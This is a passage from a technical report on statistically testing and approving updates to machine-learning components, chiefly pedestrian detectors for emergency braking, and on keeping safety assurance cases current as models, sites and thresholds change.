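n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

W is the width of the range of possible differences on one example. With scores of 0 or 1, the difference runs from −1 to 1, so W is 2. The margin, γ = D + ε, is the distance between the candidate's true performance and the tolerance limit. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, tested with a tolerance of 0.02, has a margin of 0.02.

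With eight slices, a 5% error rate and 90% power, the square roots are 1.731 and 2.093, and the square of their sum is 14.62. W² / 2γ² is 5,000, so the team needs 5,000 × 14.62, or about 73,000, examples per slice and 585,000 in all. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity.

| Case | Examples per slice |
|---|---|
| Eight slices, margin 0.02 | 73,000 |
| One slice, margin 0.02 | 53,000 |
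| 32 slices, margin 0.02 | 85,000 |
| Eight slices, margin 0.01 | 292,000 |

The margin matters far more than the number of slices, because halving it quadruples the requirement.

This general bound is pessimistic for two similar models. On most examples they agree and the difference is zero, but the bound uses only the range of the differences and not how rarely they occur. A common approximation takes this into account:

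n ≈ ρ · (z₁ + z₂)² / γ²

Here ρ is the share of examples on which exactly one of the two models is right, z₁ is 1.645 for the 5% error rate, and z₂ is 2.24 for 90% power over eight slices. In the earlier example, the incumbent and candidate differed on 210 of 10,000 pedestrians, so ρ is 0.021 and the formula gives about 800 examples per slice. The models would differ on only about 17 of those, too few for the approximation to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues warn that normal approximations lack the guarantee of the general bound. A team should use the approximation to plan the sample size and an exact paired test to make the decision.

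A small required sample can also mean that the tolerance was set carelessly. If the incumbent misses 2% of pedestrians, a tolerance of 0.02 lets a candidate miss twice as many. With a tolerance of 0.002, testing a candidate that is as good as the incumbent takes about 79,000 examples per slice by the approximation and 7.3 million by the general bound.

All of these figures count independent examples, so for a braking function the team should count encounters and not images.

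### When there is too little data to approve anything

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on real data, a public set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a slice with a tolerance of 0.03. In five runs they trained the incumbent further on only the digits 0 to 4, which reduced its average accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. In five other runs they trained it further on all ten digits, which raised its average accuracy to 95.9%. They then built candidates by blending the old and new parameters. The procedure kept the incumbent in all ten runs.

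No candidate could have passed the release test, because it had only 35 to 37 images of each digit, which gave an uncertainty of about 0.41 under the general bound. A candidate would have needed a measured improvement of about 38 percentage points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time. Even reducing the uncertainty to 0.03 would have required about 6,700 images per digit. The runs show that the fallback works, but they provide no evidence that the procedure can approve a useful update on real data.

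Before testing, a team can calculate the statistical power for its smallest slice. If the power is too low, the team can collect more examples for the slices that need them, use a test that accounts for how often the models agree, or wait for a candidate with a larger improvement. It can also reconsider the tolerance, as long as it does so before seeing the results and bases the change on the harm a loss would cause. Low power does not justify switching to the no-harm rule.

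Another way to save effort is to label only the examples on which the models disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that if both models give the same answer, the difference between their scores is zero whatever the right answer is. If the models disagree on a share r of inputs, the candidate's error rate can be at most r higher than the incumbent's. The resulting method, DISCERN, has two stages:

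1. Run both models on unlabelled data. If the upper confidence limit on r is below the tolerance, approve the candidate without any labels.
2. Otherwise, label a random sample of the disagreements and estimate the difference from those.

The confidence limits remain valid however often the team checks them, so the team can keep adding examples until it reaches a decision. An ordinary test would not be valid if used this way, because each extra check gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

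Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models, mostly image and text classifiers with only their last stage retrained or altered. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates that could be approved needed no labels. Where the models disagreed more often, the median number of labels needed was 327, compared with 2,906 when labelling every example. The method detected 651 of 660 deliberately introduced losses of at least 2 points and never raised an alarm about a harmless update.

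In the pedestrian example, the team would have to examine 210 cases instead of 10,000. The method does not find the 80 pedestrians whom both models missed, so it can show that a candidate is no worse than the incumbent but not that it meets a limit on missed pedestrians. It also works less well for slices such as images containing children, which someone usually has to identify by eye, than for night scenes, which software can recognise without a label. The choice of which disagreements to label must not depend on the outcome. Labelling cases because drivers had complained about them, for example, would bias the estimate.

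Keeping the old model may also be dangerous, for example when the update was meant to fix ghost braking. If the team still can't approve the new model in such a case, it can restrict the operating conditions until it has more data, or someone with the authority to accept the risk can approve a limited staged release. The team should record this as a decision to accept uncertainty, not as a passed test.

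### How tolerable losses add up

A non-inferiority test allows each new model to perform slightly worse than the one it replaces. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and each update may add 0.2 percentage points, ten updates can double the miss rate even if every update passes the test. In drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before, this is called bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the approval of new versions of diagnostic software. A new version had to improve sensitivity (the share of ill people it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and neither could fall by more than 5 percentage points. They compared policies that judged the new version against different earlier versions.

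In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. In another, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Policy | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
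| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against the last approved version let the software lose more than 7 points in the slow decline, although no single step was supposed to lose more than 5. Testing against the original prevented this, but once the software had improved, this policy kept approving versions that were worse than the one they replaced. The original was weak in that simulation, so almost any later version could beat it.

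Testing against every approved version worked in both cases, because a new version then has to stay close to the best one so far on each measure. It needs no correction for the number of earlier versions, for the same reason that slices need none. But it slows good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for testing against the last approved version. This policy also limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving period of 15 steps. Feng, Emerson and Simon found that controlling errors indefinitely would slow updates too much, and suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

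Another remedy is a cumulative budget, for example a total loss of at most 0.3 points on any slice until the next full review. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but do not test it. DISCERN instead budgets for errors. It can divide a 5% error rate over an unlimited series of updates, giving smaller shares to later ones, so that the probability of even one false verdict stays below 5%. Balachandran's claim that this rules out bio-creep holds only for losses beyond the tolerance. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points under a 1-point tolerance would all be correctly approved, and the model would end up 9 points worse.

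For a braking function, it is best to test each candidate against every approved version and against the absolute limits from the safety goals. Testing against the limits shows whether a series of updates has brought performance below the required minimum, and comparison with earlier versions shows whether an update has lost improvements above that minimum. The team has to keep the old models working so that it can run them on new data.

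These comparisons assume that conditions stay much the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the ranking of the models change over time, testing against every approved version averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. A version that looked better during the test could be worse soon afterwards.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a system that uses recent results to adjust how readily it approves updates, and that can decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. If conditions change only gradually, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin. This suits software whose user can make the decision instead. In emergency braking, however, the penalty for declining depends on whether someone is in the road.

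### Using the same test data again

Collecting new test data for every update is expensive, so teams are tempted to reuse old data. If they do, developers learn something about those particular examples from each result, and later models can fit them by accident.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) showed that reusing test data can lead to worse models being approved, even if developers learn only whether each model passed. They began with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, tested each on the same 100 examples, and made further changes in the same direction whenever one passed. Without a correction, the test approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the test results indicated that AUC (the probability that a model scores a random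 positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Their remedy begins by telling the developers only whether a model is "approved" or "not approved". The developers can take one of two paths after each answer, so a sequence of 15 tests could draw on 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among these would control the risk, but a model would have to pass each test at a significance level of about 0.0003%, which few good models could do.

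Feng, Pennello and colleagues make the correction less strict in three ways. When a model passes, its share of the error rate goes to later tests. Successive models are usually similar, so their results are correlated and the correction can be smaller. It can be smaller still if the developers write down in advance exactly how they expect to update the model and then stay close to that plan. In a simulation with 800 examples and 15 tests, the equal division approved two updates on average and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while the full method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. In the simulation with the developer who overfitted, all the corrected methods kept the risk of approving an inferior model to the intended 10%.

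Restricting the answer to one word is awkward in safety work because developers need to know which pedestrians a model missed. The team can give them detailed results from a separate set of examples and have a different group hold the release set. If the release test reveals a new danger, that group should still tell the developers the details, then stop using those examples in release tests.

### Certifying what an update left unchanged

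A non-inferiority test compares averages, so an update can pass while changing many individual decisions. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) proposed testing whether an update changed the model's decisions only where the developers said it would.

Before training, the developers define a region of inputs, such as medical questions, and publish a hash of the definition. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would no longer match if they edited the definition later. After training, they run both models on unlabelled inputs and measure the leakage:

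λ = P(the two models decide differently | the input lies outside the region)

An update receives a certificate if λ is below a stated limit with enough confidence. The test needs no labels because it compares the models only with each other. To certify a limit of 2% with 95% confidence, the more efficient of the two proposed tests needs 172 inputs outside the region if no decisions changed. If λ is 1%, half the limit, it needs about 1,070.

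Usama and Qadir tested language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions, and found that ordinary updates changed answers well beyond their target. Training one 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% to other questions. Average accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, which hid the 7.7% of non-medical answers that had switched between right and wrong.

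Adding a training penalty for departing from the incumbent's answers on unlabelled questions reduced the leakage. The penalty resembles the methods that limit negative flips, but it uses inputs that the update is not meant to affect. The medical update's leakage fell to 3.3%, or to 1.4% with a stronger penalty. On the two main models, the six updates trained with the penalty covered medical questions, legal questions and a relabelling rule. All six could be certified at a limit of 5% after 200 to 1,750 inputs, while none of the versions trained without it could. The penalty sometimes reduced the intended benefit, and it removed part of the small gain on medical questions.

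The limits also add up over successive updates, so the share of decisions outside all the declared regions on which the final model differs from the original can be at most the sum of the individual leakages. Four successive updates to one model changed 19.0% of these decisions with ordinary training and 4.3% with the penalty. At 5% per update, the guarantee becomes meaningless after about 20 updates. Reusing the same inputs for several certificates is valid if no earlier result influenced which model the team trained or released. Otherwise, it is valid only with a correction that grows quickly with each update.

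Such a certificate could support a plan that a regulator has approved in advance, but it does not establish safety, because changes inside the region may be harmful and beneficial changes outside it count as leakage. An average over the area outside the region can also hide a group that the update affected badly. One update that inserted altered facts had only 5.3% leakage overall but changed about 90% of the answers to a set of closely related questions. Usama and Qadir therefore recommend separate certificates for groups that matter. The method failed altogether for open-ended chat, because processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model was unchanged.

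Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a pedestrian detector, and a 5% limit would be far too loose for one. Suppose a team retrains a detector on night images and declares night scenes as the region. If the retrained detector changed 5% of its decisions about pedestrians in daylight, all for the worse, a miss rate of 2% would rise to 7%. With a limit of 0.1%, the team would need up to about 3,700 independent daytime encounters with no changed decisions. Few retrained detectors are likely to manage that, and the team would have to fall back on labelled tests of the daylight slices.

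## Building an assurance case that can be updated often

When a team releases a retrained detector, the assurance case still describes the old one. Redoing the whole case for every release would be slow, but changing only the version number may leave false claims in place. The team needs a case built so that each change affects few parts, and a reliable way to find those parts.

### Finding what a change affects

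Engineers call this work change impact analysis. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires it when a modification affects an earlier phase of development. As *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) explains, the analysis must identify the affected software modules and the earlier safety activities the team must repeat.

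*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes how developers traditionally maintain a safety case by hand after a system changes. They decide whether the evidence still supports the claims, check whether the argument reflects new or updated requirements, and review the argument's logic.

A change can affect a part of the case directly or through other parts. Replacing a detector directly affects its test report and indirectly affects every claim that depends on those results. Following such links shows only what the change might invalidate. *Assurance Case Maintenance* describes a tool from fortiss, a German research institute, that marks these potential effects. A safety engineer then decides which are real.

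*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, GSN-IA, that compares the old and new system models, follows the links into the safety case, and marks which parts of the case to revise, recheck or reuse. The table shows these labels, applied by hand, for the invented pedestrian-detector case after retraining from version 4 to version 5.

| Part of the case | Label | Reason |
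|---|---|---|
| Context: detector version 4 | Revise | The version has changed |
| Context: city streets, up to 50 km/h, no snow | Reuse | The operating conditions are the same |
| Test reports for day and night | Revise | They describe version 4 |
| Claims that the detector stays within its limit | Recheck | The limit is the same, but the new results may exceed it |
| Justification: night images hold less detail | Reuse | It concerns the images, not the detector |
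| Assumption: the hazard analysis found every situation in which a miss leads to harm | Reuse | The analysis does not depend on the model's parameters |

A tool that applied GSN's rules strictly would also flag the justification about night images, because the detector version is context for everything beneath it. Unnecessary flags waste time and may lead engineers to ignore flags. A missed flag is worse, because it leaves an invalid claim in the case.

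### Separating the task from the model

A team can reduce the rework by making most of its claims about the task, such as detecting vehicles, and as few as possible about a particular model. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides a template that connects a limit on crashes to limits on a detector's errors through a series of calculations. The choice of claims depends on the task, and only the detector's error rates depend directly on the model.

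Their example is a self-driving car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a laser-based detector called PointPillars.

1. Find the dangerous pattern of errors. The detector processes 10 frames a second. Physical analysis and simulation showed that losing the stopped car for 0.48 seconds, or about 5 frames, could cause a crash. The tracking software loses an object only after 9 consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.
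2. Measure how often the detector misses the car ahead, separately for crowded scenes and other scenes, and add a margin for sampling error.
3. Calculate the probability of at least 14 misses in the longest approach, which lasts 55 frames. This uses the same formula as the No Entry signs and also assumes that misses are independent.
4. Weight the results by how common crowded scenes are.

| | Crowded scenes | Other scenes |
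|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Miss rate with margin (99% confidence) | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 4.3% | 97.3% |

The weighted total is about 1 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. After retraining the detector, the team repeats the measurements in step 2, and a computer recalculates the rest. The analysis in step 1 remains valid as long as the tracker, the brakes and the frame rate stay the same.

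Suppose a retrained detector misses the car ahead in 6 crowded frames instead of 3, but in 60 of the other frames instead of 77. Total misses fall from 80 to 66, yet the calculated limit rises 45-fold, to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per approach. By recalculating the limit, the team would notice a possible regression that they could not see from the total. With only 67 crowded frames, they would need more data to find out whether the regression is real.

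Salay and colleagues' final result amounts to a limit of one crash per 5,000 kilometres from this hazard alone, given their assumption of one such approach every 500 metres. The result looks very small in the form they give, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic in places, such as counting every run with 14 misses as a crash. Even so, it demonstrates the method and does not show that the car is safe.

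### The factory vehicle

An assurance case also contains assumptions about the surroundings, and these can become false even if the model has not changed. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking. Factories differ in corridor width and vehicle speed, so a safety case that is valid at one site may be invalid at another.

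The original case treats false alarms as a matter of performance, not safety. If the vehicle stops for nothing, the one behind has room to stop too. Cheng and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula, which in simplified form is

(gap ≥ B) ∧ (false alarm) ∧ (combined sensors report an object) → (gap > 0 until the vehicle has stopped)

Here the gap is the distance to the following vehicle, B is that vehicle's maximum braking distance, ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right".

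They attach tags such as "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive" to the terms and store them in a database. If the vehicles at a new site are faster, an engineer can search for "braking distance", and the tool highlights the evidence and assumptions that the higher speed may affect.

The table uses invented figures to show how a new site can make the assumption false. Both vehicles travel at the same speed, and the following vehicle reacts after 0.5 seconds, then slows at 1 m/s².

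| | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Distance travelled while reacting | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Distance travelled while braking | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Total distance needed to stop | 1 m | 3 m |
| Gap between the vehicles | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

At the old site, the following vehicle can stop within the gap. Suppose that at the new site the front vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and stops after 1 metre. The following vehicle then has 2.5 metres to stop but needs 3, so it hits the front vehicle at 1 m/s. The detector's false-alarm rate is unchanged, but its false alarms can now cause collisions.

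Evaluating the formula would not reveal this problem. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. At the new site, the gap is smaller than the braking distance, so the "if" part is false and a tool would mark the formula as valid. The team therefore has to store "gap ≥ B" as a separate assumption and check it at every site. Cheng and colleagues note that they simplified the formula substantially, but a team that copied it would miss this problem.

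They propose three levels of response to a change, in order of difficulty:

1. Update a parameter. If all the evidence remains valid, the team changes the stored value and closes the task. For example, a higher frame rate lets the vehicle react sooner, so it travels less far before stopping. Because the argument may have gaps, the team may still want to repeat some of the tests.

2. Make the evidence valid again. The team might collect more data and improve the model until every piece of evidence holds. At the invented new site, it could instead have the traffic-control software keep vehicles at least 3 metres apart, and the original argument would apply again.

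3. Restructure the argument. This is necessary if the old structure no longer fits, for example because the team replaces object detection with semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel and makes different kinds of errors. At the new site, it would be necessary if people drove the following vehicles and nothing could enforce the gap. False alarms would then need their own safety goal, limit and tests, and engineers would have to rework the argument by hand.

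The frame-rate example belongs at the first level only if false alarms are harmless. A higher frame rate also gives the detector more chances per hour to raise a false alarm, so the same change would need fresh tests at the new site, where false alarms can cause harm.

Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that displays the argument, searches the tags and highlights invalid evidence. They report no measurements of how much work it saved or how many affected parts it missed, and they recommend the method mainly for early prototyping.

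### Linking the case to engineering models

Tags work only if someone has chosen them well. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues (2020), in *Checkable Safety Cases*, instead link claims directly to entries in the hazard list, the requirements and the system design. Each type of claim has a fixed meaning, so a tool can work out which changes matter to it. They illustrate this with a system that drives a car through intersections:

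- Engineers deleted a requirement to detect potholes and small objects because it hindered the system's performance. The tool warned that a claim now referred to a missing requirement.
- They added a requirement after deciding to use cameras at short range. The tool warned that no claim covered it.
- They changed "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in a requirement. The existing verification became out of date, because the two zones need different sensing.

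The tool also checks whether each new requirement traces back to the right safety goal and whether the requirements derived from a goal have suitable integrity levels, which determine how rigorous their development must be.

These checks give fewer unnecessary warnings than a tool that flags every part linked to a change. However, they test only whether the documents agree. In the pothole example, an engineer could clear the warning by deleting the claim, without showing that the car can safely ignore potholes.

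The method also requires machine-readable models of all the safety documents, but many companies keep theirs as plain text or in tools that cannot exchange data. Cârlan and colleagues had not yet automated checks for changes in the operating conditions. Retraining a learned detector can also leave the system design unchanged, so a team using this approach should link its evidence to the particular model file and data sets as well. Replacing either would then mark the old results as out of date.

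### Transfer assurance

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose making the amount of assurance work proportionate to the size of the change. In current practice, they write, a team that retrains a model has to go through all of AMLAS again. They take their idea from transfer learning, in which developers keep most layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. The process has three stages:

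1. Initial development. The team builds the model and its safety case using AMLAS, then uses the assumptions and context in the case to decide what to monitor.
2. Change analysis. When monitoring or a developer's proposal prompts a change, people assess its effect on the case and record their reasoning. They may decide to restrict the operating conditions instead of retraining.
3. Redevelopment. The team retrains the model and repeats only the AMLAS activities that the change affects.

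If the team adds a new subclass of object, for example, it has to justify the new images and any changed labels, but it may not need to justify the older data again.

Picardi and colleagues suggest that the fixed layers may also need no new assurance, but that saving is less certain. The fixed layers still calculate the same values from each image, but the retrained layers can combine those values differently, so the model's answer may change for any image. Fixing layers can save work on data and training records, but the team still has to test the complete model.

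The table applies the approach to three changes to a pedestrian detector.

| AMLAS stage | Raise the decision threshold | Retrain with more images of children | Sell the car in another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Keep | Keep | Look for new hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Keep | Keep | Recheck limits that depend on local traffic |
| 3. Data | Keep | Check the new images | Check that the data represent local roads |
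| 4. Learning | Record the reason for the new threshold | Repeat | Keep, unless the model needs retraining |
| 5. Verification | Recalculate both error rates for every slice | Repeat all tests | Test on local data |
| 6. Deployment | Test the complete braking function | Test the complete braking function | Test the complete braking function locally |

The team can recalculate the error rates for a new threshold without rerunning the model, but only if it stored the confidence score for every test object, not just the number of errors.

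Transfer assurance is still a concept that Picardi and colleagues did not test. They acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partially re-assuring a model that learns incrementally. They also offer no guidance on when a team should collect more data, label subclasses or restrict the conditions of use.

### The continuous-evolution pattern

Some AI systems change so often that a team needs a standard argument for updates. In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published a reusable one called the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, and it has four supports:

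- The team followed a formal procedure for changing the system.
- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- Safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the case, stay within limits set in advance.
- Records show that someone revalidated and approved the updated case.

The second support has the same weakness as the "no harm detected" rule, so a team using the pattern should replace it with a non-inferiority test on each slice. Lee and colleagues call for non-inferiority in another of their patterns, which compares an AI system with an existing process when nobody knows the right answers.

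Their case study tested only that comparison pattern. Two people normally assess government tenders, and the study replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o. In 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% with the AI reviewer and 3.0% with two people, a difference of less than one tender. The study did not include a model update, so it provides no evidence about how well the continuous-evolution pattern works.

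### Automated evidence and release decisions

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026, AAAI) goes further by automating the decision whether to release an update. Each piece of evidence becomes a record with a property, a description, a metric, a value, the conditions under which it applies and a link to the supporting files. The record also contains a hash of the model or data set it describes, so evidence about an old model cannot be mistaken for evidence about a new one.

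When a component changes, the software finds everything that depends on it, rechecks those parts and reuses the stored results for the rest. It then compares the results with a written policy and allows or blocks the release. The policy can make one result depend on another, for example by counting a retrieval score only if the training run finished properly.

Zhao illustrates the method with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the team adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates the new accuracy as

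(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is a reasonable estimate for the documents if both original figures are correct. It does not show how accurate the answers will be, because users may ask mainly about the new material. In a later step of the example, monitoring finds errors in 5% of sampled answers, above the 4% limit, so the software restores the previous version.

In another example, Zhao combines two models that resist attacks on 80% and 60% of inputs, and uses the lower score as a cautious estimate for the combination. But if the combination needs both models to be right and they fail on different inputs, it could succeed on as few as 40% of inputs.

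For emergency braking, this kind of formula cannot replace testing the new detector. The records and dependency checks are more useful because they can stop a release that relies on missing or outdated tests. Zhao describes the chatbot as a proof of concept and does not compare the system's decisions with those of human reviewers.

### How much industrial evaluation exists

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) systematically reviewed work published between 2000 and 2020 on automating the maintenance of safety cases. It found 65 papers describing 26 approaches, only two of which were part of commercial tools. Companies were still maintaining their safety cases by hand, which the review describes as expensive and prone to error.

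The review found these limitations:

- Fifteen of the 26 approaches found only the parts that a change affected directly.
- Most could flag parts that were still valid.
- Only two measured the size of the effect, and one of these worked only for hardware failure rates.
- Nine gave no guidance on updating the case.
- None handled changes to assumptions about the operating environment, such as the following distance in the factory example.

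The review did not assess whether the approaches had been evaluated in industry, so it cannot give the number that had been. It also judged accuracy by unnecessary flags rather than missed effects, which are more dangerous.

Other work also shows a shortage of practical evidence. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research in which practitioners managed the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes without a record of how documents were connected. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) includes a review by Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato of 51 papers on security cases, a related subject. The review found that validation and tool support were still lacking.

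Companies and researchers are still developing the basic tools. On 2 December 2026, idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* announced Mod2SDV, a recently launched project that aims to identify automatically which safety evidence remains valid after a vehicle's software changes. The project has not yet reported any results.

### When an up-to-date case is wrong

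The main objection to automation is that it can keep every link and date in a case correct while the reasoning is wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims it will take an AI system offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. The developer has monitoring, a process for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol. Adding the premise that these three measures are sufficient makes the argument logically valid, but the premise may be false. Someone has to look for defeaters, which are reasons why part of the argument might be wrong.

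An update can easily introduce weak reasoning of this kind. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone has a new flight control system, which is meaningless unless someone explains how it differs from the old one. Another example is the claim that a drone is safe because it passed all the standard tests, which ignores any failures in real use. Software could generate both claims automatically and link them to current documents.

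A tool that automatically recalculates the assurance case for each new detector can also repeat the same mistake every time. In the stopped-car example, the margin for crowded scenes comes from an approximation that is unreliable with only 3 misses in 67 frames. An exact method raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 11% to about 15%, and the probability of 14 or more misses from 0.2% to about 3.6%. Each recalculation would also carry over the assumption that misses are independent, although Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

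One reply is that maintaining a case by hand is unreliable too. Tools are better than people at finding every use of an outdated test report, which leaves reviewers more time to examine the reasoning. This is a good argument for automating searches and calculations, but not for automating the final judgement.

A second reply is that reviewers can see from a formal argument where judgement is needed. Salay and colleagues adopt a proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby to make every step above the lowest claims a strict deduction, so that the only uncertainty is in how well the evidence supports those claims. However, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of the field, found it still unclear whether formal arguments justify greater confidence.

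Zhao would require a signed expert assessment for matters that are hard to measure, and Picardi and colleagues leave the whole impact assessment to human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review assurance cases. A signature or an automated review helps only if the reviewer can detect faulty reasoning, so the team also needs evidence of that ability.

One way to test whether tools and reviewers catch errors in an assurance case is to introduce known faults into a copy and count how many they find. For the factory vehicle, the team could set the following distance shorter than the braking distance. For a pedestrian detector, it could attach a test report from an earlier version or remove the night images from the test data. The team can then add a check for each missed fault before relying on the process for a real update.

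## Recording and justifying trade-offs in the assurance case

An assurance case can be up to date and still not show that a team traded one safety property for another. Suppose a team raises the decision threshold to reduce ghost braking. The detector now misses more pedestrians at night, but its miss rate stays within the limit. The claims about both errors are still true and the test reports are new, but the case doesn't record the trade-off. An engineer who later notices the extra misses might lower the threshold again and bring back the ghost braking.

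### Trade-off arguments for dependable systems

Researchers at the University of York studied this problem in the 2000s as part of their work on dependability, which covers safety together with properties such as security, reliability and availability. Despotou and Kelly's *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability* starts with a case that argues separately that the system is acceptably safe, acceptably secure and acceptably fast. This structure leaves out how the properties affect each other. A design may be fast enough only because it is less secure, and a change to one argument may undermine another.

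They therefore proposed a separate trade-off argument that is part of the context for all the other arguments. A claim that safety is acceptable then means that it is acceptable given the level of security and speed the team chose.

Two safety goals can conflict in the same way. Safety and speed have no common unit, but a team can compare injuries from missed pedestrians with injuries from ghost braking, which makes this trade-off easier to handle in one respect. It is also easier to overlook, because a single claim that the car is safe covers both goals.

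In *An Argument Based Approach for Assessing Design Alternatives and Facilitating Trade-offs*, Despotou and Kelly (2006) set two conditions for a justified trade-off. The benefit must be more important than the loss, and the weakened property must stay within an acceptable region. They aim for the "least worse acceptable compromise" and provide a reusable argument pattern that covers each step of the decision. The method extends ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which balances only safety and cost. Under ALARP, developers should keep reducing a risk until the cost is out of proportion to the improvement.

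Despotou (2007), in *Managing the Evolution of Dependability Cases for Systems of Systems*, developed this into a fuller framework and evaluated it through peer review, pilot studies and industrial examples. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that engineers can use the method, but weaker evidence that it improves their decisions. In related work, Bate (2008) based a trade-off method on GSN because earlier methods gave little support for maintenance and produced results of questionable integrity.

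A record of a trade-off needs more than a table of weights. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, people rate how important each objective is relative to each of the others, from 1 (equal) to 9 (very much more important), and the method converts the ratings into overall weights. As Despotou and Kelly point out, a later reader can see that someone gave a rating of 6 but not why. The method also treats the objectives as independent, even though they conflict because they depend on one another.

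### A usable record

A later reader needs enough information to repeat the decision and, if necessary, disagree with it. In an invented example, drivers complain that their cars brake for no reason near bridges, and the team raises the decision threshold.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Release 6 raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 and keeps the same model |
| Goals affected | Braking for a pedestrian in the car's path (loses); not braking hard on a clear road (gains) |
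| Reason | The car brakes falsely in 3.0% of bridge scenes, and the limit is 2% |
| Order of events | The team set limits and tolerances on 3 February and ran the tests on 20 February |
| Options rejected | Keep 0.60: breaks the bridge limit. Raise to 0.70: misses 40 more of 3,000 adults at night, over the tolerance. Retrain with images of bridges: misses 12 more of 1,000 children, over the tolerance. Switch off braking under bridges: leaves people there unprotected |
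| Who bears the loss | Mostly adults on foot at night; the gain goes to people in the car and in vehicles behind it |
| Ranking rule | Minimum standards for every slice, then lowest expected harm |
| Expected harm per year, whole fleet | 400 fewer ghost brakings at 0.002 serious injuries each (0.8 avoided); 2 more missed pedestrians at 0.2 each (0.4 caused) |
| Remaining risk | The car misses 2.0% of adults at night (limit 3%); the test includes few people in reflective workwear |
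| Accepted by | The head of vehicle safety, by name, on 12 March |
| Reopen if | Tests on 500 people in reflective workwear, due by 31 May, do not show a loss below 1 percentage point; a new estimate puts serious injuries per ghost braking below 0.001; or the model, camera or speed range changes |

The record also needs the measured gains and losses. The limits on the loss in the fourth column have 95% confidence.

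| Slice | Encounters | Errors at 0.60 → 0.65 | Change in error rate (points) | Tolerated loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed adults, day | 6,000 | 30 → 32 | +0.03 (at most 0.11) | 0.2 |
| Missed adults, night | 3,000 | 45 → 60 | +0.5 (at most 0.77) | 1.0 |
| Missed children | 1,000 | 10 → 11 | +0.1 (at most 0.47) | 0.5 |
| False braking, bridges | 2,000 | 60 → 20 | −2.0 | 0 |
| False braking, other scenes | 8,000 | 40 → 24 | −0.2 | 0 |

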